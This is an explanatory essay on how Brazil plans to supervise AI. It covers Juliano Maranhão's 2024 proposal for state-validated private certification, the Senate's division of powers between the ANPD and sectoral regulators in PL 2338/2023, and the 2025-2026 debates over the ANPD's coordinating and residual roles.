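# Juliano Maranhão on the supervisory authority and governance system for AI in Brazil

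## Maranhão's 2024 proposal for private certification validated by the state

Juliano Maranhão is a law professor at the University of São Paulo. In 2022 he sat on the Commission of Jurists, the expert group that the Senate appointed to draft an AI law. The group's draft became PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill, which would also settle which public bodies supervise AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and then sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. By 2024 Maranhão had become one of the bill's critics. In *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides for the Senate's international seminar on democracy and new technologies, Maranhão (2024) briefly proposed an alternative in which private bodies would certify responsible AI practice, companies would join voluntarily, and the state would validate the scheme.

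The slides are notes for a talk and leave out much of the connecting argument. They also lack an exact date. Maranhão cites his own article of 13 January 2024, so the talk took place after that, but senators rewrote the bill during the year and it is unclear which version he had in mind.

### The argument of the slides

Maranhão begins with what he calls vices inherited from the modern state. These are three ways in which conduct stops being optional: the state intervenes from outside, someone imposes normative expectations, or the law is used to protect individual rights. He then questions each one.

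Maranhão argues that binding rules also come from outside the state. Companies in international trade bind themselves through forms of contract that no statute provides for. National and global certification schemes, international bodies and the terms of use of digital platforms also produce binding norms. He brings up certification as an example of such rules well before he discusses AI regulation in the talk.

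He illustrates the other two doubts with examples but does not explain what they show. For imposed expectations, he cites two Supreme Court cases about whether judges may block WhatsApp. For individual rights, he cites the copyright dispute between the New York Times and OpenAI, next to the line that independent journalism is vital to democracy. He probably regards the blocking orders as conflicting with how the technology works, and the copyright suit as a private claim argued in terms of the public interest, but this is a guess.

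Maranhão describes bill PL 2338/2023 as the "traditional model". It imposes external risk-management rules on suppliers and operators in all sectors, under threat of sanction, in the name of a list of rights of "affected persons". In challenging this model, he asks what Brazil's strategy is for entering the AI market and how to generate commitment to responsible risk management.

Maranhão's criticism rests mainly on his question about commitment. A company that fears a fine has a reason to produce the documents an inspector will ask for, but no obvious reason to do more. Maranhão does not say this explicitly, but his word, *comprometimento*, suggests more than compliance.

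For the market, Maranhão proposes rules to promote innovation and remove obstacles to investment and to cooperation between public and private bodies, and for commitment, he proposes the certification scheme, with a "responsible AI" seal. He puts both under the heading "alternative or preparatory regulation for the Brazilian market" and does not choose between the two descriptions. As an alternative, the seal would replace the bill's duties, while as preparation it would come first and give companies and public bodies some practice before any duties with sanctions took effect.

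### His testimony of 2 July 2024

He returned to the market question before the Senate's AI committee on 2 July. The verbatim record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), has gaps in his speech because he took part by video and his connection kept failing.

Maranhão focused on investment, describing AI production as a chain running from energy, through data, expertise and computing power, to large models and then applications. He argued that Brazil should not settle for applying models built elsewhere. He said the country could supply the industry with clean energy, lead in Portuguese language systems, and train models on data its courts and public health service already hold, but that the original bill contained no rule on any of this. As a member of the Commission of Jurists, he had pressed hard for a chapter on promotion and investment, but the commission did not take it up.

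A later preliminary text from the Senate committee did contain such rules, with eleven measures in its article 50. Maranhão complained that in the version before the hearing, the article had become number 54 and the eleven measures had been reduced to three. He summed these up as regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) plus funding and technical resources for small and medium-sized companies. He called support for small firms very important but thought it would never get Brazil into a market where large models require heavy investment. He also objected that even the eleven measures had been only guidelines. He wanted rules that apply directly, or at least a deadline for the executive to issue them.

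### How a validated seal would work

The slides specify four elements of certification: the certifiers are private, participation is voluntary, the state validates the arrangement, and there is a seal. The rest of a working scheme has to come from general practice or from an older text that Maranhão helped to write. That text, *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20* (Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues, 2023), contains draft clauses on certification for an earlier AI bill. The online copy is dated 2023, but the draft probably dates from 2021. A deputy presented a substitute text for PL 21/20 on 28 September 2021, according to ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), and slides that the co-author Vainzof showed on 30 August 2021 contain almost the same clause on voluntary seals. Six people signed the draft and it concerned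 a different bill, so it shows what Maranhão has been willing to propose but is weaker evidence of what he meant in 2024.

Before anyone can certify a company that sells, for example, software for sorting patients in an emergency ward, somebody has to write a standard of responsible practice precise enough for an auditor to check. Maranhão's slides do not include such a standard. Under the joint draft, companies or their sector associations could write codes of conduct for high-risk systems, with technical specifications on matters such as non-discrimination, traceability, accuracy and data protection, and the competent authority could recognise them.

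The next step is the approval of certifiers, usually called accreditation. A body with public standing checks that a prospective certifier knows the field and is independent of the companies it will judge. This step is also absent from the slides, though "validated by the state" may well include it. The joint draft has a version of it, in which an entity with adequate expertise could supervise compliance with a code once the authority had accredited it.

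The company then applies, and the certifier audits it. Maranhão does not describe an audit, but in ordinary certification practice an auditor of the hospital software would read the risk analysis and the test records, ask how accurate the tool is for different groups of patients, and find out whether doctors can overrule it.

A company that passes the private certification gets a seal. The seal's value depends on its legal effect, which the slides don't address but the joint draft defines fairly exactly. Under the draft, the authority would publish a register of certification procedures and approved seals. For systems below high risk, a company's voluntary adherence to a code or a validated seal would count as evidence that it had put in place the governance measures the seal covers. This would be useful to a company facing a lawsuit or an inspection, though the evidence would not be conclusive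 and would apply only to those measures.

Certifiers normally recheck products at intervals, which is harder with AI than with most products. At the July hearing, Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, raised this difficulty in relation to a different clause, which required developers to guarantee a system for up to ten years. He said systems now change daily or faster, which makes it unclear which version the guarantee would cover. A seal raises the same problem, because an audit in March provides little information about software that the company retrained in April, unless the scheme requires the company to report significant changes and submit to a new check.

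Last, a certifier must be able to suspend or withdraw the seal when a company falls below the standard. Neither the slides nor the joint draft contains a rule for this. The omission is serious because, if companies cannot lose the seal, buyers will soon be unable to use it to identify those that still meet the standard.

The largest gap, though, is the unclear meaning of "validated". The state might approve only the standard, which would cost little but leave the public to trust certifiers paid by the companies they audit. It might also approve the certifiers, which would let it remove lax ones. Or it might review every certificate, but the scheme would then begin to resemble licensing and be much less light-touch. Each version needs a public body with different powers and a different budget.

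It is also unclear which body Maranhão would choose to validate private certification. He named no supervisor in the slides or in the recorded parts of his July testimony, and there is no known 2024 article or interview in which he states a preference for a new agency, the ANPD (the data protection regulator) or the sectoral regulators. The joint draft does not settle the question either. It leaves accreditation to an unnamed "competent control authority" and has the science ministry recognise self-regulation bodies.

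### Can private codes prevent harm?

The main reason for doubt came from Paula Guedes, who spoke at the July hearing for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a digital-rights coalition. She argued that general principles and private codes of conduct are no longer enough to prevent and mitigate the harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exclusion of marginalised groups from essential goods and services.

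The objection applies only partly to Maranhão's scheme, because an outside auditor would assess companies against a state-approved standard instead of letting them write their own codes and vouch for their own compliance. But it still applies in part because certification is voluntary. The companies most likely to apply for a seal are those already close to meeting the standard, and a careless lender or hospital supplier can stay out. If the scoring system of a bank that never sought a seal denies someone a loan on discriminatory grounds, certification gives that person no explanation, no review and no regulator to complain to. Guedes asked the senators to put credit scoring back on the list of high-risk uses.

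The joint draft had a partial remedy. To be recognised by the ministry, a self-regulation body would have to run a platform for complaints about abusive uses of AI and have a panel decide them. The panel's members would come from consumer organisations, the press, universities and companies, among others. The body would also need an independent ombudsman and would report to the ministry every six months. But the draft lists no penalties that the panel could impose, and a company outside the association would have little reason to heed the panel.

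Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, an organisation that monitors public spending and transparency, presented figures at the same hearing. In 2020 her organisation used freedom-of-information requests and questionnaires to map the AI tools in use across Brazilian public bodies, mostly federal ones. For 56 percent of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development and use, and 47 percent had no measure of effectiveness. Berti concluded that developers and users attend to these matters when the law makes them accountable, which is nearly the opposite of Maranhão's premise. Public bodies do not have competitors with better certification, so the figures do not show how private companies would respond to such competition. They do suggest that good intentions had not led to much testing by 2020.

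Guedes also answered the complaint that the bill burdens everyone. Its duties rise with risk, and she cited a European Commission study of the EU's AI law that put only 5 to 15 percent of systems in the high-risk class. If Brazil's proportions are similar, the "traditional model" would leave most developers with light obligations, and a voluntary seal would fit naturally there. In the joint draft, Maranhão and his co-authors likewise gave the seal its evidential effect in the article on systems *below* high risk. Any high-risk system needed a documented governance programme before use, including impact analysis, controls on training data, automatic logs and accuracy tests. Certification in that design supplements binding duties. It is hard to tell from four lines of text on a slide whether Maranhão had abandoned the design by 2024 or was only compressing it to fit.

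### Speed, and the hearing of 4 September 2024

The case for self-regulation that senators heard in July was largely about speed. Marcos Ferrari, who heads Conexis, the telecommunications operators' employers' association, said that his sector takes about four months to bring a self-regulatory rule from first idea into force, while some agency regulations take more than two years to be approved and longer to implement. As examples of self-regulation, he cited rules on customer service, offers and billing, and one of the earliest sector guides to good practice under the data protection law.

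The difference matters for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but the comparison overstates the case for self-regulation. It measures how quickly a sector writes a rule, not how well companies then obey it. It also comes from an industry that Ferrari himself described as highly regulated, where companies write their rules knowing that an agency can write harsher ones. A start-up selling recruitment software has no such agency over it. State validation would also narrow the difference in speed, since an official would have to examine each new standard before it was recognised.

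Ferrari said that any certification system should follow international good practice and that Brazil should not invent *jabuticabas*, Brazilian slang for things found only in Brazil, after the fruit. A purely national seal would be of limited use to exporters, who would need a second certificate for foreign buyers. Maranhão's stated aim was to bring Brazil into the global market, so a standard that other countries recognise would seem to suit him too, though he does not say whether the seal should follow one.

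The committee returned to the subject on 4 September 2024 with a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. Maranhão was not among the five speakers. Neither was Ricardo Campos, a co-author of the joint draft from Legal Grounds, an institute Maranhão directs, although the request for the hearings, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), had proposed him. The same request set aside a separate session for the powers of the supervisory authority, again without listing Maranhão.

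Much of the discussion recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) was about copyright, risk categories and industrial policy, and none of the five opening statements proposed a seal for AI systems. Christina Aires Dias of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) came closest to Maranhão's idea. She argued for "regulated self-regulation", in which companies bring each technical change to the regulator, the regulator states its concerns, and the two sides adjust the rules case by case. She wanted the bill to specify more explicitly where this would apply. When a member of the public asked how the bill would make self-regulation effective, Dias replied, without giving an example, that a regulator close to the companies would deal with abuse better than an inflexible statute could.

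Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy organisation with offices in Washington and London, asked for clear provisions on codes of practice. According to the simultaneous translation preserved in the minutes, he also suggested that companies able to demonstrate responsible practice should have this count in their favour during enforcement. A seal could serve as that demonstration, which would give companies a reason to seek certification that Maranhão's slides do not mention. This benefit depends on there being penalties to reduce, which tells against reading Maranhão's proposal as a full replacement for the bill. Without binding duties, the seal's value would depend on reputation and any preference that customers or public purchasers give it.

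Dias was also the speaker who linked self-regulation to the choice of supervisor. She argued that a single authority for the whole economy was unlikely to have enough staff or money, and that overlapping rules from a central body and a sectoral one would distort competition. If two bodies could claim a case, she would give it to the one with more expertise. That is the CNI's position, but Maranhão's proposal does not commit him to it, because a single central body could validate a private seal as easily as sectoral bodies could. The Senate chose a different arrangement in December 2024, when it passed a text with a national system for AI regulation (SIA) under the ANPD's supervision. *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (Brasil de Fato, 2024) reported that the system's members included self-regulation bodies.

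## How the 2024 Senate text divides supervision

In 2024 the Senate's AI committee divided the supervision of AI between a coordinator and existing regulators. The ANPD became the coordinator, with considerably less power than it had asked for.

### From an unnamed authority to the ANPD

On 24 April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, presented a text that combined the powers of agencies such as the Central Bank and Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, under a coordinating "competent authority". The executive would choose that authority, but the clause that should have set a deadline contained no date.

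The ANPD replied in May with its *PL 2338* (2024), a set of proposed amendments with reasons. It welcomed the hybrid design and called itself the most suitable body to lead it, citing its technical expertise and its mandate over data protection, a constitutional right that matters in both public and private life. Although the ANPD was arguing for its own expansion, the argument is reasonable up to a point, since few Brazilian regulators have a field that touches every sector. But a diagnostic program can handle patient records lawfully and still miss tumours, a problem that expertise in data protection does little to solve.

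The April text gave the competent authority full powers only where no sectoral regulator or accredited self-regulatory body existed. The ANPD objected that full and partial powers would be hard to tell apart. It wanted to regulate AI across the economy, but be required to consult sectoral regulators before making rules for their sectors. It also asked for the sole right to impose the law's penalties, for its powers over AI to prevail over those of other public bodies, and for final authority within the administration to interpret the law. It argued that a citizen's rights should not change from one sector to the next.

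In June, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024) named the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA and gave it the task of evening out regulation in sectors that use AI heavily but have no regulator. The report also gave sectoral regulators more power to decide which systems in their fields count as high-risk. Gomes drew on British and American policy, which he described as cooperation among existing regulators with some point of coordination to keep competition fair. He said he had also incorporated the decentralising approach of PL 21/20, the earlier bill from the Chamber of Deputies.

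Gomes moved the text further in that direction with his supplementary report of 28 November, *Complementação de Voto*. It gave the sectoral regulators a larger part in impact assessments, incident reports and the registration of high-risk systems. It also changed the preliminary assessment, in which a company classifies the risk of its own system before launch, from a legal duty to a good practice.

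The last dispute over the ANPD concerned its role as residual regulator, the body that regulates AI directly where no sectoral regulator exists. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the two provisions that created this role, item V of article 46 and article 47. They argued that the provisions duplicated each other and concentrated too much power in one body. On 3 December Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, kept the role but rewrote article 47 to set out the sectoral regulators' powers and let the ANPD act only where an activity had no sectoral regulator. He replied that the provisions filled a gap without creating overlap. He had a point, because without them a shop or a recruitment agency might have had no supervisor under the new law.

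The committee approved the bill on 5 December and the full Senate on 10 December. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* described the second vote as symbolic, meaning the Senate did not count individual votes. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators as opposed and shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

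The record also lists two changes made after 3 December. First, the committee accepted an amendment that Gomes had rejected two days earlier. The amendment reserves for separate legislation any regulation of online content that could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. This removes a large and contentious area from the SIA's rule-making. The plenary then adjusted the wording of article 44. Article numbers from here on refer to the 3 December text unless another version is mentioned.

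### Who belongs to the SIA and what each body does

Article 4 defines the SIA as a "regulatory ecosystem" whose main purpose is cooperation between the competent authority and the sectoral regulators, with no hierarchy among them. Sectoral regulators are federal executive bodies that already regulate a specific part of the economy or of government. The system also includes the ANPD, a cooperation council (Cria), and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA).

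The Cria is the forum for cooperation between regulators. In June Gomes accepted an amendment requiring it to stay in permanent contact with civil society as well as public bodies, and his text placed a multisectoral chamber inside it. In July he assigned the Cria to assess, with the Ministry of Labour, how AI affects the workforce. The CECIA is an advisory body. In *Complementação de Voto*, an earlier version of his November report, Gomes presented it as a way to bring new thinking into the system, in line with United Nations guidelines.

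Brasil de Fato reported that self-regulation bodies belong to the SIA, but this is less clear. A week before the Senate vote, Gomes rejected an amendment to give business confederations three seats, saying that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors. Gomes wrote the text, so his description probably deserves more weight. Companies and their associations could still take part through a body like the multisectoral chamber without being regulators.

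The ANPD has two kinds of power. As coordinator, it issues rules and guidelines that apply across sectors. Under article 7 it sets the deadlines and procedures for explaining an AI decision to the person affected, and under article 10 it issues general guidelines on how people exercise their rights, "always in formal institutional cooperation" with the sectoral regulators. As residual regulator, it has full regulatory power over the development and use of AI in activities that no other body regulates.

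The sectoral regulators apply the law in their own fields. They write the technical rules, help decide what counts as high-risk, and can keep their own registers of high-risk systems alongside the national one. Gomes rejected a proposal to make the list of high-risk uses harder to extend, arguing that a fixed list would soon be out of date and would favour companies whose uses were not on it. In exchange, he strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons when they add a use.

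Some tasks belong to the SIA as a whole. Article 1 requires it to create simplified regimes for open standards that are not high-risk, for innovation and research, and for projects in the public interest. It must also periodically study whether the law needs updating (Article 78).

The ANPD had also asked for guarantees of independence, because the competent authority would have to supervise the government's own use of AI. It wanted the law to rule out hierarchical control and give its directors fixed terms. The December definition contains neither guarantee. It provides only for technical and decision-making autonomy, and drops the financial autonomy included in the April version. A statute on the ANPD itself could supply the same protections.

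### How the text handles conflicts between regulators

The text's main way of avoiding conflict is to divide supervision by sector. If an activity has a regulator, that regulator supervises it; otherwise, the ANPD does. For matters that cross sectors, such as the right to an explanation, the text relies on joint work and on the Cria.

This settles the easy cases. Cases are harder when two regulators both have a plausible claim, or when the ANPD thinks a sectoral regulator has misread the law. In May, the ANPD proposed that its own view should prevail. The Senate's definition of the SIA suggests that it would not, because a coordinator with no hierarchical authority cannot order the Central Bank to change its interpretation. Similarly, the April text required the coordinator to comment on other regulators' draft rules but made those comments non-binding.

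If regulators cannot settle a disagreement through discussion, it would therefore probably go to court, where judges would look at the statutes that gave each regulator its powers. Article 11 lets affected people and groups go to court whether or not the regulators disagree. This design causes delay, and a company subject to two regulators that disagree may have to satisfy both while it waits. However, it also prevents a body with little experience of banking or medicine from overruling regulators that have it.

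Under the text, a company could also be penalized twice for the same conduct, once under the AI law and again under the data protection law or the consumer code. Several senators proposed barring the second penalty, but Gomes rejected each version.

### Codes, self-regulatory bodies and certification

The 2023 bill already allowed companies to write codes of good practice. In June, Gomes added self-regulation, seals and certifying bodies, which he called stronger instruments of regulatory collaboration.

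A code is the lightest of these. Companies may write one, alone or through an association, to organise how they meet the law's requirements, but it does not replace them.

As worded, the April text would have denied the competent authority its full powers over an activity with no sectoral regulator if that activity had an accredited self-regulatory body. An industry could in principle have escaped direct state supervision by organising its own supervision. The ANPD asked the senators to remove the exception, arguing that self-regulation should complement state regulation, not block it. By December, Gomes was describing the authority's residual power as covering every activity without a sectoral regulator, and he no longer mentioned an exception for self-regulatory bodies. On that description, an association's rules can add to a company's obligations without exempting it from state supervision.

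On 4 July, two days after Maranhão spoke to the committee, Gomes accepted amendments on certification from Senators Izalci Lucas and Vanderlan Cardoso in a *Complementação de Voto*. Article 40 of that version now allowed self-regulation to include adopting internationally recognised standards and certification models, and the competent authority would encourage companies to use them. This addresses the concern about a purely national seal that Ferrari of Conexis had raised at the hearing where Maranhão spoke, though nothing links Maranhão to the amendments.

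The July report also made the sectoral regulators responsible for certification and for accrediting certifying bodies, each within its existing legal powers. This wording would not give a regulator the power to accredit if it lacked one already. In sectors without a regulator, the ANPD would presumably do this work as part of its residual role.

In November Gomes also allowed certifiers to contribute to the classification and management of risk. He described this as co-regulation, in which public and private bodies share the work. A certifier's findings could thus influence how dangerous a regulator judges a system to be. The regulator still decides, and a certified company remains subject to inspection and penalties.

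### A hospital and a chain of shops

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. The software's sectoral regulator is Anvisa, the federal agency that approves medical products. The April text listed diagnostic aids as high-risk where they could endanger a patient's physical integrity. Gomes later narrowed several categories, so the software's classification would depend on the final list and on Anvisa's rules.

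If the software is high-risk, Anvisa writes the technical requirements, such as how accurate it must be for different groups of patients. Anvisa also helps determine what the impact assessment must contain. Article 6 gives the patient the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. The ANPD sets the deadline for the explanation, because that rule is the same for every sector.

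Anvisa would also inspect. If the software began to miss tumours after an update, the company would report the serious incident mainly through the sectoral regulator. The November changes came partly from an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, who was concerned about the health sector and wanted companies to report an incident only once.

It is slightly less clear who would impose penalties. The April text named only the competent authority as the body that imposes them, and the ANPD wanted that power to be exclusive. Under the December version of article 47, Anvisa would probably impose them, because the ANPD can act as regulator only where an activity has no sectoral regulator. The ANPD would still have its separate powers under the data protection law, so the hospital or the supplier could face both regulators if the supplier had misused patients' scans to train the software.

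If a chain of clothes shops uses a program to sort job applications, the ANPD writes the rules, inspects the company and imposes any penalty, because retail has no regulator of its own. Recruitment was on the April list of high-risk uses, and Gomes rejected an amendment that would have deleted the bill's provisions on workers, including an item in the high-risk list. A rejected applicant could therefore ask for an explanation and human review, and complain to the ANPD if the company refused.

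Such complaints could be numerous, and in May the ANPD had asked for permission to analyse them in groups and give standard responses. Otherwise, it warned, people would expect it to be as large as the judiciary. An applicant's complaint may therefore help to start an investigation without producing a decision on the individual case.

The two examples are simple because each user belongs to one sector. If a bank bought the same recruitment program, the Central Bank would seem to be the supervisor, although hiring is not its speciality. The supplier would then answer to one regulator for the version sold to the bank and to another for the version sold to the shops. The duty to cooperate is meant for cases like this, and the outcome would depend largely on whether the Central Bank and the ANPD agreed on common requirements.

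### The certification articles beside Maranhão's proposal

The wording on certification in Maranhão's 2024 slides can be compared with that in the Senate text, but this does not show what he thought of the SIA.

Maranhão and the Senate text both treat certification as voluntary. Maranhão says so directly, and the Senate text includes recognised certification among the things that self-regulation *may* cover. Under the Senate text, however, a company that declines certification must still meet the duties attached to a high-risk system. In his slides, Maranhão criticises duties of that kind and does not say whether any would remain.

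The Senate text differs slightly from Maranhão's proposal on who certifies. Maranhão proposes private bodies. The Senate text also allows for certifying bodies, but the July report gives the sectoral regulators a role in certification as well. Anvisa might therefore assess hospital software itself or leave the work to a private laboratory it had accredited.

The Senate text describes the state's role more specifically than Maranhão's phrase "validated by the state". It has public regulators accredit the certifiers and divides that job among the sectors. This is compatible with his phrase and with the 2021 joint draft, but it is no reason to think he would have picked the same regulators.

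The Senate text keeps administrative penalties in article 50, which conflicts with Maranhão's scheme if he meant it as an alternative to the bill. The two are more compatible if he meant it as preparation, because the July version would bring the supervision chapter into force on publication but delay the article on penalties. Gomes explained the delay as time for companies to adapt before regulators could punish them. A voluntary seal could be useful in that period, although the penalties would take effect whether or not companies had adopted it.

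## The dispute over the ANPD's role in 2025 and 2026

The Chamber of Deputies gave PL 2338/2023 to a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, Ribeiro's report by 25 November, and a committee vote in November or December. The hearings ran roughly on schedule, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025), an organisation that teaches and campaigns on data protection, counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September. Ribeiro missed his deadline. By then the dispute over supervision was mainly about which powers to leave to the ANPD after the sectoral regulators had received theirs.

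### Kaufman's case for a rotating coordinator

Dora Kaufman, who teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, argued against the ANPD's central role at the hearing of 16 September 2025. She said the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. She wanted a law of general principles under which the sectoral regulators would take the lead, and she asked the deputies to name those regulators in the bill. She listed thirteen, including the Central Bank, Anatel and the agencies for water, mining and cinema.

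Kaufman proposed that ministries regulate AI in sectors that have no regulator, each with its own regulatory staff. She listed seven, including Labour, Agriculture, and Industry and Commerce. The SIA would harmonise the sectoral rules and spread good practice, and its members would elect one of themselves to coordinate it for two years. The bill would then not need a residual regulator. The ANPD was not among her thirteen, so it is unclear whether it could serve as coordinator.

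Kaufman gave no figure for the share of AI that uses personal data. Her premise is plausible if one counts applications, since software that forecasts demand or inspects parts on a production line needs little information about individuals. But the bill imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, many of which cannot work without personal data, such as programs that sort job applicants or read patients' scans. The ANPD's expertise is therefore relevant to a larger share of these systems than of AI as a whole.

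The plan would also require some twenty bodies to each learn how to examine AI systems. Kaufman acknowledged this drawback and made training a precondition for both the agencies and the ministries. A coordinator that changed every two years would have trouble keeping its expertise. Ministries also answer directly to the president, which makes it awkward for them to judge the government's own AI. But no single body could dominate the others, and the Ministry of Labour would probably understand a dispute over recruitment software better than the ANPD would. Kaufman also wanted Congress to have stronger means of holding ministries and agencies to account.

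### Steibel on fragmentation and residual authority

Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, had raised narrower problems on 6 August in *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas* ("the umbrella dilemma") (Steibel, 2025). Steibel pointed out that the Senate text splits the rules for a single system among several bodies. The sectoral regulators settle the technical aspects of high-risk uses. The competent authority sets the criteria for impact assessments, following guidelines from the Cria, the SIA's cooperation council. It also decides, together with the rest of the SIA, when developers of general-purpose models may follow simpler rules. A company that builds a hospital tool on such a model could have to follow all of these rules.

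Steibel proposed adding a paragraph to article 1 so that the sectoral regulator's rules would prevail in its own sector. The ANPD had asked the Senate for nearly the opposite in May 2024. Steibel's change would make it clear to companies which rules apply in most conflicts, but not when a product belongs to two sectors.

He also proposed amending article 47 so that the residual regulator would act "within the scope of its attributions". He does not explain the effect in his slides. The phrase may only restate that an agency needs a legal basis for what it does. But the ANPD's existing attributions are mostly in data protection, and a court could read the phrase as limiting its residual role to AI that processes personal data. A program that controls machinery in an otherwise unregulated factory might then have no AI supervisor.

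How much this matters depends on the size of the unregulated economy. Steibel's slides, which list large Brazilian companies by sector, give some idea of it. Retail comes first at R$374 billion, while IT and telecommunications come tenth at R$122 billion. Retail has no regulator, so the residual regulator would be responsible for the largest sector on the list, a much bigger role than "residual" suggests.

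### Palma's case for a permanent one

Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, a professor of public law, gave the fullest defence of the ANPD's role. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, Palma (2025) answered five questions from Data Privacy Brasil. Data Privacy Brasil assumed in its questions that the ANPD would be the coordinator, and it asked whether Congress should amend the law on regulatory agencies to reinforce that role, as it had for competition, consumer and environmental policy. The opinion is therefore mostly about how to make the ANPD's role work and does not compare the ANPD with other candidates.

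Palma shares much of Kaufman's starting point. She rejects a "super agency" because no single authority could have the knowledge or the budget to regulate uses of AI as different as monitoring dams, analysing clinical tests and managing motorway traffic. She also argues that companies would find one powerful agency easier to capture.

She draws a different conclusion from this because she reads the coordinator as a generalist that leaves the specific rules to the sectoral regulators. If the ANPD only has to decide what every impact assessment must contain, it matters less that the agency knows nothing about dams. This answers Kaufman well on coordination, but less well on the residual role, in which the ANPD would have to regulate particular uses itself, including many that don't involve personal data.

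Palma also thinks that the law should name the coordinator, and that this body should be dedicated to AI and have no hierarchical authority over the others. This would rule out rotating the role. She argues that a coordinator is needed to keep the rules reasonably uniform and to take urgent measures to protect people where no regulator exists.

The Senate text leaves conflicts between regulators largely to discussion and the courts. She proposes a unified agenda of planned AI rules, coordinated decisions, and mechanisms for settling disputes. Some of this would require changes to the agencies law as well as the AI bill. If a bank buys recruitment software, for example, the Central Bank and the ANPD might both be planning rules for it. A shared agenda would show this early, and the two could make a joint decision so that the bank would not have to meet two sets of requirements.

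Palma would also clarify the several terms the bill uses for the coordinator's rules. She would call the binding ones "general norms" and treat "guidelines" as recommendations only. This small change would prevent many disputes over whether a sectoral regulator has to follow a given document.

Palma is sceptical about penalties. She says Brazilian authorities detect few violations and collect very little of the fines they impose, so the federal agencies have turned to agreements in which a company invests in something useful instead of paying. If she is right, which body negotiates with a company matters more than which body may fine it, a question the ANPD and the senators spent some effort on in 2024.

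### The executive's bill of 8 December 2025

The federal government then sent Congress its own bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025. CGI.br (2026), the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, explained that the government wanted to avoid a "defect of initiative". Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies or reorganise their work, but a senator proposed PL 2338. If the ANPD's new powers came from PL 2338 alone, a company facing a fine could argue in court that the agency had never validly received them.

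The bill deals almost entirely with institutions. People's rights, the list of penalties and most of the companies' duties remain in PL 2338, so the executive's version of the SIA would have little to enforce if Congress passed this bill alone.

Marques Junior (2025) of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers noted that the text alters the arrangements in PL 2338 and forwarded it to the institute's AI committee for study. The main change is a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), which would be the highest body for AI policy and consist of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. The bill does not name the ministries.

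The CBIA would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sectoral regulators would implement. It would also issue guidelines on how the sectoral regulators coordinate their powers, and it could require them or the ANPD to open a review of the high-risk uses. It would have to consult the other SIA members before approving guidelines, but their advice would not bind it.

Under the bill, the ANPD would keep the regulatory side of coordination. It would issue binding general rules on disclosure, impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents, and could sign agreements with other regulators to divide responsibilities. Strategic direction would pass to a council on which ministers could outnumber the ANPD five to one. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm TozziniFreire, is therefore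 only partly right to describe the bill as making the ANPD the coordinating entity.

The executive's bill keeps the ANPD's residual role and widens it slightly. Article 47 of the Senate text covers economic activities without a regulator, whereas article 6 of the executive's bill covers "economic and social" ones. A charity that uses AI to decide which families receive help would fall more clearly under the ANPD in the executive's bill.

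Supervision of the government's own AI looks weaker. The ANPD could ask a public body what data it used to train a high-risk system, but the relevant clause lets the agency respond only with recommendations and technical notes. Ministries that use such systems could also sit on the council that sets the ANPD's strategic guidelines. The bill does not give the council power to overturn the ANPD's individual decisions, so the danger is indirect pressure.

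The bill keeps the name Cria but turns the regulators' council into an advisory committee of civil society and business. Regulators would lose their permanent forum and have to rely on agreements, consultations and joint investigations. CGI.br used most of its note to ask for a seat on the new committee.

The bill would have the ANPD and the sectoral regulators encourage internationally recognised certification schemes, and it lists self-regulation among the instruments that sectoral regulators should promote. It has no procedure for the state to validate a private seal of the kind Maranhão proposed in 2024, though the ANPD would accredit some private institutions to access data for audits and research. Sectoral regulators could settle irregularities by agreement with a company, which fits Palma's view of how enforcement works in practice.

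### The ANPD as an agency

The government had already turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency by the time the bill arrived. It did so in 2025 through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but needs confirmation by Congress. According to the ANPD, the measure became Law 15,352 of 25 February 2026. "Agency" replaced "Authority" in the ANPD's name, and the initials stayed the same.

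Federal regulatory agencies in Brazil have directors with fixed terms and no hierarchical superior, so the change of status largely gave the ANPD the independence it had asked the Senate for. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, also saw the change as increasing the ANPD's capacity to inspect.

The ANPD has been slower to build technical capacity. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reported on 2 September that the agency was setting up an internal AI centre, twenty-one months after the Senate chose it as coordinator. Lucas Anjos, its superintendent for technological innovation, said the centre would provide infrastructure and specialised training so that the agency could analyse AI within its existing remit. He added that AI was already among the main concerns of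 the inspection and regulation teams, regardless of what happened to the bills.

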